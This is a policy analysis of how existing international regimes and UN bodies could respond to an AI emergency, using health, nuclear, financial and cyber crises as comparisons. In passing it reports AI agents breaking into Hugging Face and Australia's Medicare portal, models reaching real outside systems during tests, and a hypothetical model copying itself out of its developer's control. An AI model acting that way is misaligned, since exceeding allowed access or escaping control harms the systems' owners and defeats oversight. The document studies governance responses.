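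WHO's members adopted amendments on 1 June 2024 that took effect on 19 September 2025. The amendments create a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", and require each state to name an authority to coordinate the work at home. They keep the 48-hour and 24-hour limits. Governments turned down a proposed "early action alert" for events short of an emergency. Eleven states have rejected the amendments, seven of them only until their parliaments approve. The other four, including the United States, which has since left WHO, seem to object mainly on grounds of sovereignty. A separate Pandemic Agreement, which WHO dates to 20 May 2025, still lacks its annex on sharing pathogens and the resulting vaccines. Negotiators hope to have the annex ready for May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

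In May 2026 the WHO Director-General declared an emergency over Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda before convening a committee, which WHO (2026) described as a first. He had consulted both countries' health ministers. The committee met on 19 May, two days after the declaration, according to WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026). Yet by 17 November the Congo had 11,613 confirmed cases and 5,678 deaths, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). WHO named insecurity as the greatest obstacle, and most of the recent deaths had occurred outside treatment centres. An early declaration gives responders more time, but they still need money, staff and safe access.

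### Nuclear: Chernobyl and the 1986 conventions

A reactor at the Chernobyl power plant in Soviet Ukraine exploded at 1:23 a.m. Moscow time on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government told no other country. On the morning of 28 April, monitors at Forsmark, a Swedish nuclear plant more than 1,000 kilometres away, detected radioactive material on a worker's shoes. Swedish officials ruled out a leak of their own, worked out from the wind where the material had come from, and asked Moscow for an explanation. Soviet media acknowledged the accident that evening, almost 68 hours after the explosion.

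The Soviet Union broke no notification treaty after the Chernobyl accident, because none covered it. Experts from member states of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) met in Vienna that summer and drafted two conventions in about four weeks, one on early notification and one on assistance. The member states adopted both on 26 September 1986, five months after the accident. The notification convention took effect a month later and the assistance convention in February 1987. According to Chatham House, Cold War tensions had previously blocked binding rules, and the IAEA helped by providing a place to negotiate. The IAEA had also done much of the drafting in advance, in guidelines on reporting accidents and on mutual assistance that it published in 1984 and 1985.

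Under the notification convention, a state must "forthwith" notify countries that an accident could affect, directly or through the IAEA. It has to give the time, place and nature of the accident and then keep supplying data. The text sets no deadline in hours, and reporting an accident with a nuclear weapon is voluntary. The assistance convention lets a state ask others for experts and equipment. Nobody has to provide them, and the state that asks keeps overall control of the work on its territory.

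The IAEA has run an Incident and Emergency Centre since 2005, which governments can reach at any hour. The centre checks that messages are genuine, passes them to other states' contact points, and matches requests for help with teams that governments have already registered. The IAEA is an autonomous organisation with close ties to the UN, unlike WHO, which is a UN specialised agency.

Officials also have a common scale for describing an accident's severity, which the IAEA and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency introduced in 1990. It runs from 1 to 7, and each level is roughly ten times as severe as the one below. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, values such scales because they let people in different organisations understand one another without negotiating terms during a crisis. That benefit depends on the country where the accident happens rating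 it promptly and accurately. Japan first rated the Fukushima accident of March 2011 at level 4, raised it to 5 a week after it began, and reached 7, the same level as Chernobyl, only after a month.

The IAEA cannot force a state to admit to a nuclear accident or punish it for failing to report one. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium in the air. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, but Russia denied that any of its plants was responsible, and no state ever reported an accident. The agency has had more success as a neutral presence. In September 2022, it stationed experts at Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia plant, which Russian forces had occupied, while each side accused the other of shelling the site. The experts reported the damage but did not say who had caused it. That restraint probably helped them to stay, but it also shows that, to keep its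 access, an agency may have to give up making the finding that an accused or injured government most wants.

### Finance: dollars within days

When the American investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008, banks around the world became afraid to lend to one another. European banks in particular were short of dollars, which their own central banks could not create. The main remedy was the swap line, in which the US Federal Reserve gives a foreign central bank dollars in exchange for its currency. The foreign central bank lends the dollars to its own banks, and the two central banks later reverse the exchange at the original rate.

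The Federal Reserve had opened swap lines to the European Central Bank and the Swiss National Bank in December 2007, so the tool was ready when Lehman failed in September 2008. Three days after the failure, the Federal Reserve enlarged both lines and added new ones for Britain, Japan and Canada. On 8 October, six central banks cut interest rates together. On 13 October, the Federal Reserve removed the limits on the European, British and Swiss lines. By the end of the month, 14 central banks had access, and lending through the lines passed $500 billion in December.

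None of this went through the UN, although the International Monetary Fund, formally one of its specialised agencies, made emergency loans to countries such as Iceland and Hungary. No international rule obliged the central banks to act. They could move quickly because a few officials had the legal authority to commit very large sums, knew one another from regular meetings in Basel, and agreed about what was going wrong. Chatham House adds that emergency powers let them bypass people who could normally have blocked or delayed a decision.

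Governments coordinated less well. On 30 September 2008, Ireland guaranteed the deposits and most debts of its main banks without its neighbours' agreement. This gave savers reason to move money from British banks to Irish ones and put pressure on other European governments to offer their own guarantees. Access to dollars was also uneven, because the Federal Reserve chose which countries got a swap line.

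Leaders of the G20, a group of large economies whose finance ministers had met since 1999, gathered for the first time in November 2008. At their London summit on 2 April 2009, six and a half months after Lehman's collapse, they created the Financial Stability Board to watch for dangers to the financial system and coordinate standards. They built it from an existing body, the Financial Stability Forum, which a smaller group of rich countries had set up in 1999. The board replaced the forum and kept its base in Basel, but has more members and a wider mandate. Its charter creates no legal obligations. It relies on reviews by other members and pressure from the G20, and national authorities turn its standards into law.

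One of the later reforms suggests how a trigger might work for AI. Regulators score the world's largest banks by their importance to the financial system, and a bank that crosses a threshold automatically faces closer supervision and must hold more capital, without anyone having to prove that it is dangerous enough. But Chatham House notes that mostly rich countries designed such rules, and many other countries harmed by the crisis had little say.

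### Cyber: WannaCry and the response networks

On 12 May 2017, a program called WannaCry began encrypting files on computers around the world and demanding payment to unlock them. It spread by itself between computers through a flaw in Windows. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. Chatham House reports that WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. It disrupted more than a third of the trusts in England's National Health Service, some of which shut down their own systems as a precaution because central advice had not come early enough. The attack cost the health service £92 million and the world about $8 billion.

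Marcus Hutchins, a private researcher in England, largely stopped the spread that same day. While examining the code, he noticed that it tried to contact a web address that nobody owned, and he registered the address. WannaCry was written to shut down if it got an answer. Security companies and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, then only a few months old, led the rest of the British response, mostly through informal contacts. The United States and Britain formally blamed North Korea in December 2017, seven months after the attack.

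Contacts between such responders go back to November 1988, when a self-spreading program disabled a large part of the early internet. The US government then funded the first computer emergency response team, at Carnegie Mellon University. Other countries and companies set up their own teams, and in 1990 these formed an association, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams. Members voluntarily share warnings, samples of malicious code and repairs. The association has no authority over them and is not part of the UN. In 2016 the EU gave its national teams a legal basis for working together, and WannaCry was their first real test.

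Law enforcement has a separate network under the 2001 Budapest Convention, a treaty of the Council of Europe, which is not part of the UN either. Each party must keep a contact point open day and night. If French investigators learned that a server in Japan held traces of an attack, their contact point could ask Japan's to make the server's operator preserve the data. France would then have at least 60 days to file a formal request for it. Japan could compel the operator to comply, but preserving evidence does not stop an attack. Russia, China and North Korea are not parties. A UN cybercrime convention that the General Assembly adopted in December 2024 provides for a similar network, also for criminal cases.

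### Testing Chatham House's four factors

No treaty required the central banks or the security researchers to act, yet both did so within three days.

| Emergency | Link to the UN | What the system can compel | First response | New international rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | WHO is a UN specialised agency | States must notify and answer queries; no penalty | Alert to all governments after 5 days; declaration after 30 | Amendments after 53 months |
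| Chernobyl | The IAEA is autonomous, with ties to the UN | Since 1986, states must notify; no penalty | Soviet admission after 68 hours | Two conventions after 5 months |
| Financial crisis of 2008 | Mostly outside | Nothing across borders | New dollar lines after 3 days | Financial Stability Board after 6½ months |
| WannaCry | Outside | Parties to the Budapest Convention must preserve data on request | Spread stopped within a day | No new international body |

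*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House paper by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), offers an explanation for such differences. It compares the financial crisis, WannaCry and COVID-19, and identifies four factors that decide whether a crisis leads to effective governance. The first is framing, because governments accept stronger measures if they see an event as a shared danger rather than someone else's isolated failure. The second is authority that others recognise as legitimate, without which responses stall or fragment. The third is existing pathways for turning a decision into action, such as legal mandates, forums or emergency procedures. The fourth is that the main actors' incentives align for long enough to make the change last.

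The financial crisis was large and urgent, and the institutions that responded had credibility and a mandate. COVID-19 was also large and urgent, but governments fought over the virus's origin, distrusted expert advice and competed for vaccines. The WannaCry cyberattack led to reforms in Britain, where a technical agency had both credibility and a mandate, but it led to few international reforms because no institution had jurisdiction.

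The authors conclude from this that crises speed up existing mechanisms "but rarely create them from scratch". The wider record mostly supports this. The nuclear conventions grew out of guidelines that the IAEA had already published, the Financial Stability Board out of an older forum, and the health amendments out of regulations with roots in 1951. The nuclear case also supports the authors' advice to prepare "off-the-shelf" treaty texts for AI now.

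There are exceptions, however. Arab oil producers imposed an embargo in October 1973, and 13 months later 16 oil-importing countries agreed to set up the International Energy Agency, a new body designed for emergencies. If members lost 7% of their normal supply, they had to cut consumption and share oil. The US government also created the first computer emergency response team within weeks. But each had an established host, the OECD for the agency and a university for the response team. A small group can evidently set up a new body quickly in a crisis if an existing organization will host it. None of these examples involved rivals as suspicious of each other as the United States and China.

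Having an institution in place before an emergency isn't enough either. WHO had worked under the 2005 International Health Regulations for more than 12 years before COVID-19. Chatham House attributes WHO's failure partly to its lack of enforcement powers, but the Financial Stability Board and the IAEA have none either. A better explanation may be that WHO didn't control the tools it needed. It could declare an emergency, but only governments could test travellers, trace contacts or close schools. By contrast, the central bankers who coordinated the 2008 response could create the money themselves, and the researcher who stopped WannaCry only had to register a domain name.

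Three cases are also a weak basis for a general rule. They were chosen to differ in impact, interdependence and type of response, which is sensible for illustrating a range, but their outcomes were already known. With four factors and three cases, several other explanations would fit equally well. All three were famous, so they provide little evidence about crises that passed without anyone demanding reform. Long-established fields such as banking and health nearly always have institutions by the time a crisis comes, so it is unsurprising that reformers used them, and this is not evidence of what happens in a field that has none.

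The evidence seems to cast doubt on Chatham House's view that reform is likelier when a crisis harms all major powers equally. Chatham House says all major economies faced bank failures in 2008, but Canada's banks survived without a collapse. Chernobyl harmed the Soviet Union far more than the United States, yet both countries supported the conventions. Shared fear of another accident may matter more than whether the damage was equal.

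The paper also focuses mainly on what governments build after a crisis, while a coordinating body has to work during one. Governments can succeed at one and fail at the other. WannaCry ended within days and left almost no international institutions behind. The response to Chernobyl began dreadfully but led to two treaties within five months.

### Where AI differs

Health, nuclear and financial officials know roughly what kind of event they are looking for, but AI can cause harm in any of these fields, or in several at once. Mengesha gives the examples of a cyberattack that compromises safety procedures in a biological laboratory and a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but then does nothing alarming. It isn't clear where either would fall on a severity scale. This uncertainty could also weaken cooperation before any crisis. In experiments Mengesha cites, players had to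 contribute jointly to avert a climate catastrophe. When they did not know where the danger threshold lay, cooperation collapsed, even among players who wanted it to succeed.

AI emergencies also differ in who holds the evidence. In January 2020, the Chinese government controlled access to Wuhan but not all knowledge of the virus. Several laboratories in China had sequenced it, the genome became public on 11 January, and doctors abroad could examine their own patients. With an AI agent, the decisive records may exist only on its developer's servers, yet the older conventions require notification from states, not companies.

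Software can also spread faster than these systems can react. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update and withdrew it 78 minutes later. By then it had crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. Under a rule like the one in the health regulations, a government could have taken almost three more days to notify anyone. If an AI emergency moved that fast, responders would need to have agreed in advance who may act without waiting for a meeting.

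Mengesha adds that older systems built trust and routine over decades, while there may not be time to learn from a series of smaller AI disasters. He proposes a registry in which AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans before a crisis, stating what they would do in a given scenario and what would prompt them to act. A public authority would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans. Nobody has tried this for AI, and companies have reason to resist because a published plan reduces their freedom to decide later.

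AI may be easier to contain in one respect, because a company can stop a model that runs only on its own servers, as OpenAI did in July 2026, while nobody can switch off a virus or a burning reactor. But the company has to know it has a problem, and outsiders may have no way to alert it. Radiation crosses borders and sets off alarms, so Sweden detected the Chernobyl accident without being told by Moscow. The break-in at Australia's Medicare portal set off no such alarm and came to light only through OpenAI's own records. A government that hides a reactor accident can expect its neighbours to detect it within days, but a company or state that hid an AI incident might never be found out. A duty to notify would therefore achieve much less unless someone outside had the right to inspect the logs.

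## What could the United Nations do in an AI emergency today?

Within a day of learning about an AI emergency, the United Nations could raise an alarm and bring governments together. It could also order states to act, but only if none of the five permanent members of the Security Council vetoed the order. No UN office has the job of receiving warnings about AI, judging how severe they are, or keeping staff on duty to respond. The UN would have to rely on its 1945 Charter and on later decisions that its members made with wars, epidemics and natural disasters in mind.

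The Secretary-General heads the UN's staff. The Security Council, which has 15 members, is responsible for international peace and security, and each of the 193 member states has one vote in the General Assembly. Two technical bodies could support them. The Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET) is a small unit of the UN's staff in New York, and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is the UN agency for radio and telecommunications.

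| Tool | Legal basis | Who can use it | Speed | What it binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert to the Security Council | Charter, Article 99 | The Secretary-General alone | Same day | Nobody |
| Security Council measures | Charter, Articles 25 and 39 to 42 | Nine of the 15 members, if no permanent member vetoes | Hours to months | All member states |
| Emergency session of the General Assembly | Assembly resolution 377 A of 1950 | Nine Council members, or a majority of UN members | Meeting within 24 hours, resolution within days | Nobody; it recommends |
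| ODET | Assembly decision of December 2024 | The Secretary-General | No emergency procedure | Nobody |
| ITU | Its constitution, the Radio Regulations and a 1998 disaster treaty | Its member states | Equipment within days of a request | States, on the use of radio and networks; most technical standards are voluntary |

### The Secretary-General's alarm

Article 99 of the UN Charter allows the Secretary-General to bring to the Security Council any matter that, in his or her opinion, may threaten international peace and security. This wording suits AI emergencies well because the Secretary-General could act on credible suspicion, without proving that AI had caused the event or waiting for a government to complain.

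The Council can ignore such an alert, and results have varied widely. On 13 July 1960, Dag Hammarskjöld used Article 99 when order collapsed in newly independent Congo. The Council met that evening and authorised a UN force before dawn, and the first troops landed the next day. António Guterres invoked the same article over the war in Gaza on 6 December 2023. Two days later, 13 of the 15 members voted for a ceasefire, but the United States vetoed it.

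The Secretary-General also has to know that something is wrong. No rule requires a government or a company to tell the UN about an AI incident, so in July 2026 OpenAI had no duty to inform Guterres before it informed the public.

The Secretary-General can sometimes send investigators. Since the 1980s, any member state has been able to request an inquiry into the suspected use of chemical or biological weapons. Syria did so in March 2013, and Ban Ki-moon set up a team within days, but arguments over access kept it out of the country for nearly five months, until August. The team's mandate allowed it to establish whether chemical weapons had been used, but not who had used them. An AI inquiry on this model would face the same limits on access and attribution, and the existing mandate covers AI only if the suspected result is a chemical or biological attack. For anything else, the Secretary-General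 would need the consent of the state where the records were held.

### Binding measures and the veto

The Security Council is the only UN organ that could compel states to contain an AI emergency. It would first have to determine, under Article 39, that there was a threat to the peace. The threat need not be military. In September 2014 the Council called the Ebola outbreak in West Africa a threat to peace. Article 41 then allows measures short of force, including the "complete or partial interruption" of radio and other means of communication. The Council could plausibly order every state to make data centres on its territory cut off a particular AI system. The order would bind Malaysia, or any other country where the computers were, which a direct line between Washington and Beijing could not do. Each government would still have to instruct the companies involved to comply.

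The Security Council can act quickly. Seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, it required all states to criminalise the financing of terrorism, a duty that would normally have taken a treaty. But in 2020 the Council took 100 days to endorse Guterres's call for a ceasefire during the COVID-19 pandemic, largely because the United States and China could not agree on whether to mention the World Health Organization.

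China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States can each veto a substantive decision of the UN Security Council. China and the United States, which have most of the leading AI laboratories, can therefore each block any Council order aimed at those laboratories. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on a peaceful settlement, but not when it votes on binding measures. In *Complex Global Shocks, Emergency Platforms, and United Nations Reform* (2024), Peter Hoffman of the New School in New York lists the veto among the causes of failed UN responses to large crises, along with overlapping agencies and a lack of money.

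The veto would matter less in some AI emergencies than in others. If an agent that no government controlled were damaging hospitals in China, Europe and the United States, all five permanent members would have reason to stop it. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, described this kind of danger to the Council in September 2026 as one that "none can contain alone", according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). If one permanent member suspected another of having sent the agent, an order, the UN's strongest power, would be very unlikely, even though that is when rivals most need an outside authority.

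No member can veto a meeting, however, because adding an item to the agenda is a procedural question, which any nine members can decide. Every Council member must keep a representative at UN headquarters at all times, so ambassadors could gather within hours. They might have little to discuss at first. In the Hugging Face case, even the company responsible did not know for a week what had happened.

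### When the Council is blocked

The General Assembly can take up a threat to peace when a veto stops the Security Council from acting. Under the 1950 "Uniting for Peace" resolution, it can meet in an emergency special session within 24 hours. On 25 February 2022, Russia vetoed a Council resolution on its invasion of Ukraine. Two days later, the Council called an emergency session by a procedural vote, which Russia could not veto. On 2 March, 141 states voted to demand that Russia withdraw, but it did not.

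The General Assembly could ask all governments to search for copies of a dangerous model or to protect the systems it was attacking. A request might be enough for these tasks because most governments would want to do them anyway, but an Assembly resolution could not force a data centre to shut down. The Assembly can also support a new operation, as it did in September 2014 when it backed the Secretary-General's plan for the UN's first emergency health mission, to fight Ebola. Staff began work within days, but WHO had declared the international emergency six weeks earlier.

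### The two technical bodies

The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET) replaced the office of the UN's technology envoy in January 2025. The former envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, leads it. ODET advises the Secretary-General, supports UN talks on AI and follows up on the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 agreement among member states on digital cooperation. It cannot require companies to provide information, and it has no desk staffed around the clock.

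Chatham House nonetheless suggests that ODET could write protocols for AI incidents that cross borders. Unlike a treaty, these internal protocols could take effect without every government's agreement. They could specify whom ODET calls, who briefs the Secretary-General, and what information the UN requests from a company. This looks like the easiest improvement available to the UN, although the protocols would direct only UN staff.

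The ITU has a firmer legal basis but a narrower job. Its members have agreed by treaty how to share radio frequencies and to give priority to messages about safety of life. If a state suspends international telecommunications, it must immediately notify the other members through the ITU's head. That rule might cover a government that cut its networks off from other countries to keep an AI agent out, but not a company that switched off a model. The Tampere Convention of 1998 makes it easier to bring emergency communications equipment into a disaster area, and the ITU lends satellite equipment to governments that ask.

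The ITU also works on AI, mainly on standards, testing and access. In July 2026, it helped launch a commission of roughly 44 members, including heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, 2026). Those contacts might be useful in a crisis, but the commission's priority is the 2.2 billion people still offline. The ITU could help keep governments talking during an AI emergency, but it has no mandate to decide whether a model caused it.

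### The Emergency Platform

Guterres had already tried to give the UN a general procedure for emergencies that do not belong to any one agency. In *Our Common Agenda*, a set of reform proposals from September 2021, he called for an Emergency Platform. It would have been a set of rules, rather than a permanent body, for bringing together governments, UN agencies, development banks, companies and experts in a crisis, with regular exercises beforehand. Under the 2021 proposal, any sufficiently large crisis would trigger the platform automatically, whatever its cause.

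A policy brief of March 2023 replaced the automatic trigger with a decision by the Secretary-General, who would first consult the presidents of the General Assembly and the Security Council, national and regional authorities, and the relevant international organisations. According to Hoffman, the Secretary-General would consider how severe the crisis was, how many people and countries it had reached, how many sectors it affected, and whether existing arrangements could cope. A team of technical experts would then assemble, and participants would make public commitments to help. The possible uses included disruption of cyberspace and digital connectivity, so a large AI emergency could have qualified.

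The platform Guterres proposed might not have covered a smaller AI emergency. He wanted it for "complex global shocks", which he defined as events that severely disrupt life for a significant proportion of the world's population and have secondary effects across several sectors. COVID-19 was his model for such a shock. An AI agent that disabled hospitals in four countries could exceed what any one of them could handle, which would meet Truby's definition of an AI emergency, without coming close to a global shock. Consultations on whether to convene the platform could also have taken longer than the attack.

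Most member states liked the general idea, but Hoffman expected the G77, a large group of developing countries, and China to argue that a crisis would reach the threshold only when it hurt rich countries. A debt crisis can devastate poor countries without disturbing wealthy ones, so the platform might mobilise the world's resources mainly for the powerful. States also argued about which data should count, and some objected to giving the Secretary-General standing authority to act. They feared this would intrude on their sovereignty or the Council's role, or duplicate the work of existing UN agencies.

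Negotiators of the Pact for the Future, which world leaders adopted in September 2024, reduced the proposal in stages. The July draft still contained "emergency platforms". Hoffman, writing in early September, thought states would agree on some modest version, but they agreed on less. Action 54 of the Pact recognises the UN's central role in responding to complex global shocks and upholds the Secretary-General's role in convening states. It asks the Secretary-General to consider ways to strengthen the UN's response within existing authorities, in consultation with member states and without duplicating what exists. It contains no trigger for activating a platform and no standing permission to do so.

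The practical loss may be smaller than it seems, because a Secretary-General can assemble a crisis group anyway. Guterres did this in spring 2022, when the war in Ukraine drove up the cost of food and energy. That group had no power over governments either. In 2024, states refused to commit in advance to taking part, a commitment that would have saved the most time in an AI emergency. They were rejecting a general mechanism and might accept a narrower one for AI, but they would raise the same arguments about sovereignty and duplication.

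### The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN has two new bodies devoted to AI, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The General Assembly established both in August 2025 (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*). Before that, Guterres convened an advisory group on AI in 2023, and all 193 member states adopted the Global Digital Compact in 2024. The founding resolution limits both bodies to civilian AI. That limit would hinder an investigation into whether a break-in was an accident or a military operation.

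The panel has 40 experts from every region, who serve in a personal capacity rather than for their governments. Bengio chairs it with Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner from the Philippines. Its task is to assess existing research in an annual report, with shorter briefs in between. The Assembly asked for reports that are relevant to policy but do not prescribe it. The panel cannot inspect a laboratory, require a company to hand over records, or declare an emergency.

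The panel's preliminary report came out on 1 July 2026, ten days before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. According to Tanner and colleagues, the panel found that the length of software tasks agents can do was doubling roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lagged behind. It also warned that by the time evidence of a danger is clear, it may be too late to act. But the co-chairs declined to make policy recommendations because they believed these would politicise the panel's work as a source of evidence.

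That refusal is sensible for a scientific body that needs governments on all sides to accept its findings, but it would be a serious handicap in an emergency. Officials deciding whether to disconnect a service need someone to tell them what to do before the evidence is complete, and WHO's experience in January 2020 showed the danger of waiting for confirmation. If the panel gave such advice, each warning would risk its reputation for neutrality.

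The panel can work faster than a yearly schedule. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) reports that the panel published an account of the Hugging Face break-in as the General Assembly opened in September 2026, two months after the event. That is quick for an international scientific review, and the account gave every government the same explanation of a complicated event. Chatham House suggests the panel could host reviews after a crisis, which would suit it much better than responding to one.

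The Global Dialogue is a meeting with no power to make rules. It was first held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, co-chaired by the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. All 193 UN member states could take part, alongside companies, researchers and civil society. The organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Governments ranked help with building their own AI capacity first, while most of the other groups ranked safety first. The outcome is a non-binding summary by the co-chairs.

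Kawamori reports in *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* that Egriselda López, one of those co-chairs, called the Dialogue the UN's first platform for discussing AI governance. Tanner and colleagues summarised a later expert discussion in which some participants saw Geneva as the first real chance for developing countries to influence AI governance. Others found the discussion too abstract. The panel's mandate lasts three years, but the Dialogue may currently meet only once more, in New York in May 2027.

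Neither body is an emergency service, but the Dialogue could help prepare for an emergency. Chatham House suggests using it for informal talks on agreements that states would keep ready until a crisis made them acceptable. Those talks would have to begin soon, because the Dialogue has only one session left.

### Truby's plan

Truby, who holds a UNESCO chair in Singapore, accepts that the UN has no plan for an AI emergency, but argues that international law already contains most of the parts in its rules on health emergencies, nuclear accidents, telecommunications and cybercrime. Truby proposes that governments "stitch together what already exists" and rehearse it, and sees no need for a new global agency. Simon Chesterman and Wendy Hall, by contrast, call one urgent in *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (2026).

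Under the plan, governments would first adopt the common definition of an AI emergency, so that nobody has to debate the term during the first hours. They would then agree on triggers and a simple severity scale, by which officials would know when a routine incident had become an international alert. When an event met a trigger, a coordinator the governments had already chosen would convene them, with support from technical experts, police and disaster specialists. Linked reporting systems would let countries and companies exchange the essential facts in minutes rather than days.

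Public messages would go out through authenticated analogue channels, such as radio, in case people no longer trusted what they saw online. Finally, governments would have a list of containment measures ready, which might include slowing high-risk AI services or moving critical infrastructure to manual control. In the later article on superintelligent AI, Truby adds a single authorised channel for communication and containment, so that governments and companies don't make conflicting decisions or send the system conflicting messages.

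Individual countries would do much of the work. Each would name its round-the-clock contact point, check whether its emergency powers cover AI infrastructure, and register the senders and message templates that the public should trust. It would also take part in joint exercises covering floods of disinformation, model failures and outages across several sectors. Truby also wants governments to adopt quantum-resistant encryption before an attack forces them to, which is a reasonable precaution but has little to do with coordination.

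Truby gives several reasons for putting the international part of the response inside the UN. An AI emergency would not stop at the borders of an alliance, so the response should include every country. One shared system would reduce duplication among rival coalitions. The UN could give technical help to countries with little AI expertise, so that a few powerful countries didn't have to carry the whole burden. UN involvement would also add legitimacy and constrain the use of extraordinary powers, which Truby thinks should be lawful, proportionate and open to review.

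The argument about inclusion is the most persuasive of these. With an inclusive system, Australia would have had a recognised contact after the Medicare breach instead of a public inbox. The argument about duplication is weaker because the UN already has the panel, the Dialogue, ODET and the ITU working on parts of AI, and somebody would have to coordinate them first.

No international court routinely reviews Security Council decisions. For years, people could not appeal to an independent body when governments froze their assets on the Council's orders. The Council created an ombudsperson for its al-Qaeda sanctions list only in December 2009, a year after the EU's highest court struck down European measures that implemented the list. An order to shut down an AI service could affect far more people, so the rules for reviewing such orders would have to be in place before anyone issued one.

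The claim that no new agency is necessary can be tested part by part.

| Part of the plan | What existing mandates allow | What needs new consent |
|---|---|---|
| Definition, triggers and severity scale | The panel can supply evidence, and the Dialogue can discuss drafts | Governments have to adopt them, though not necessarily by treaty |
| Named coordinator | The Secretary-General can appoint an official and convene states | Governments have to agree to respond, and someone has to pay for staff day and night |
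| Rapid reporting | Companies and states can report voluntarily, and ODET can write a protocol | A duty on states to notify, national laws that bind companies, and rules on confidentiality |
| Authenticated communication | The ITU has radio rules, emergency equipment and a standard format for public alerts | Each country has to register trusted senders and test them |
| Containment measures | Governments can act at home, and the Council can order them to | Advance agreement on measures, or the approval of all five permanent members at the time |
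| Help for weaker states | UN disaster teams can come when a government asks | Funding, computing power, and specialists whom governments and companies will lend |
| Review afterwards | The Secretary-General or the Assembly can commission one | Access to the records of the company and the states involved |

Truby is largely right about convening and communication. The Secretary-General could name a coordinator tomorrow, and the ITU already runs much of what emergency messaging requires. A severity scale might not need a treaty, since countries use the nuclear scale voluntarily. The IAEA coordinates a joint plan that sets out what more than a dozen international organisations, some of them outside the UN, would each do in a radiation emergency. A similar plan for AI could include the ITU for networks, WHO for hospitals and Interpol for crime.

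The claim is much weaker for notification and containment. The IAEA can coordinate because states accepted a duty to report nuclear accidents. No comparable duty exists for AI, and the older treaties Truby cites cannot create one by analogy. If an AI agent damaged a reactor, the nuclear convention would apply to the release of radiation. If it emptied bank accounts or shut down ports, no emergency treaty would require the developer's home state to warn anyone. The general legal duty to prevent serious harm to other countries might require a warning, but lawyers could argue for months about whether it applied.

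The phrase "no new agency" also leaves open how large the coordinator's office would become. To check reports at any hour, the office would need technical staff, secure communications, agreements with companies and a budget. Governments could call this a unit of ODET and avoid negotiating a founding treaty, which is an advantage. But a unit able to do everything in the plan would resemble a small agency, and the UN is short of money. Truby's approach is best understood as a way to start sooner and add the powers that require consent later.

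### What speakers asked the Security Council for

The Council held its first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, under the United Kingdom's presidency, and the United States convened another in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). The meeting that France called on 23 September 2026 was the first specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. It came at the end of a summer of incidents, according to Stanciuc's *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (2026). These included the Hugging Face break-in, in which investigators counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days, and four cases in which Anthropic's models reached real outside systems during tests.

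Bengio, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face briefed the Council. Their proposals, as Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports them, overlapped most on incidents.

| Speaker | Proposal on incidents | Other proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Bengio | A common definition and a shared reporting mechanism | Agreements to promote AI that is safe by design |
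| Altman | Fast, accurate systems for reporting and classifying incidents, and secure channels for sharing new threats | Common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks |
| Amodei | A notification system for incidents significant to global security | A ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, ways to verify commitments, and common tests |
| Delangue | Stronger standards for monitoring and disclosure, with mandatory sharing of full agent traces | Wider use of open-source AI tools |

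These proposals would fill the gaps in notification and classification that the summer's cases exposed, but they differ on which incidents would count. The Medicare breach would probably fall within Bengio's shared reporting mechanism, but Amodei's threshold could exclude it because the harm was small. With a low threshold, a report of the breach would have alerted other governments to look for similar break-ins, but a small UN office could also receive more reports than it could handle.

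Delangue's proposal is the most demanding. An agent's trace is the record of what it did at each step. Because traces can reveal secrets as well as what caused an incident, companies and governments would probably insist on limiting who could see them.

Altman told the Council that laboratories in San Francisco could not make the most important decisions alone. But OpenAI had taken 29 days to tell Australia about a breach it had already recorded. Companies can adopt much of what Altman and Amodei proposed before governments require it, so how they handle the next incident will be better evidence of their support than their speeches.

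According to Xinhua, none of the four asked the Council to name a coordinator or prepare containment orders. Liberia's ambassador came closer to doing so. *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (The News International, 2026) reports the ambassador's argument that the Council could not wait for a collapse before organising a collective defence, and that any technology affecting war, sovereignty and geopolitical stability was within its remit. France also argued that AI fell under the Council's responsibility for security, because it spreads expertise that people could use for cyber, biological or chemical attacks.

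The five veto holders were further apart. France's foreign minister urged states to write rules together within the UN and establish a global governance mechanism, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. Britain called for transparency from companies and better protection against AI accidents. Russia said that each state should decide its own controls and that any dialogue should be between governments and rest on consensus. The United States rejected international controls altogether. The meeting was a briefing, at which members listen and make statements, so they did not have to settle these differences.

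### China's UN-centred position

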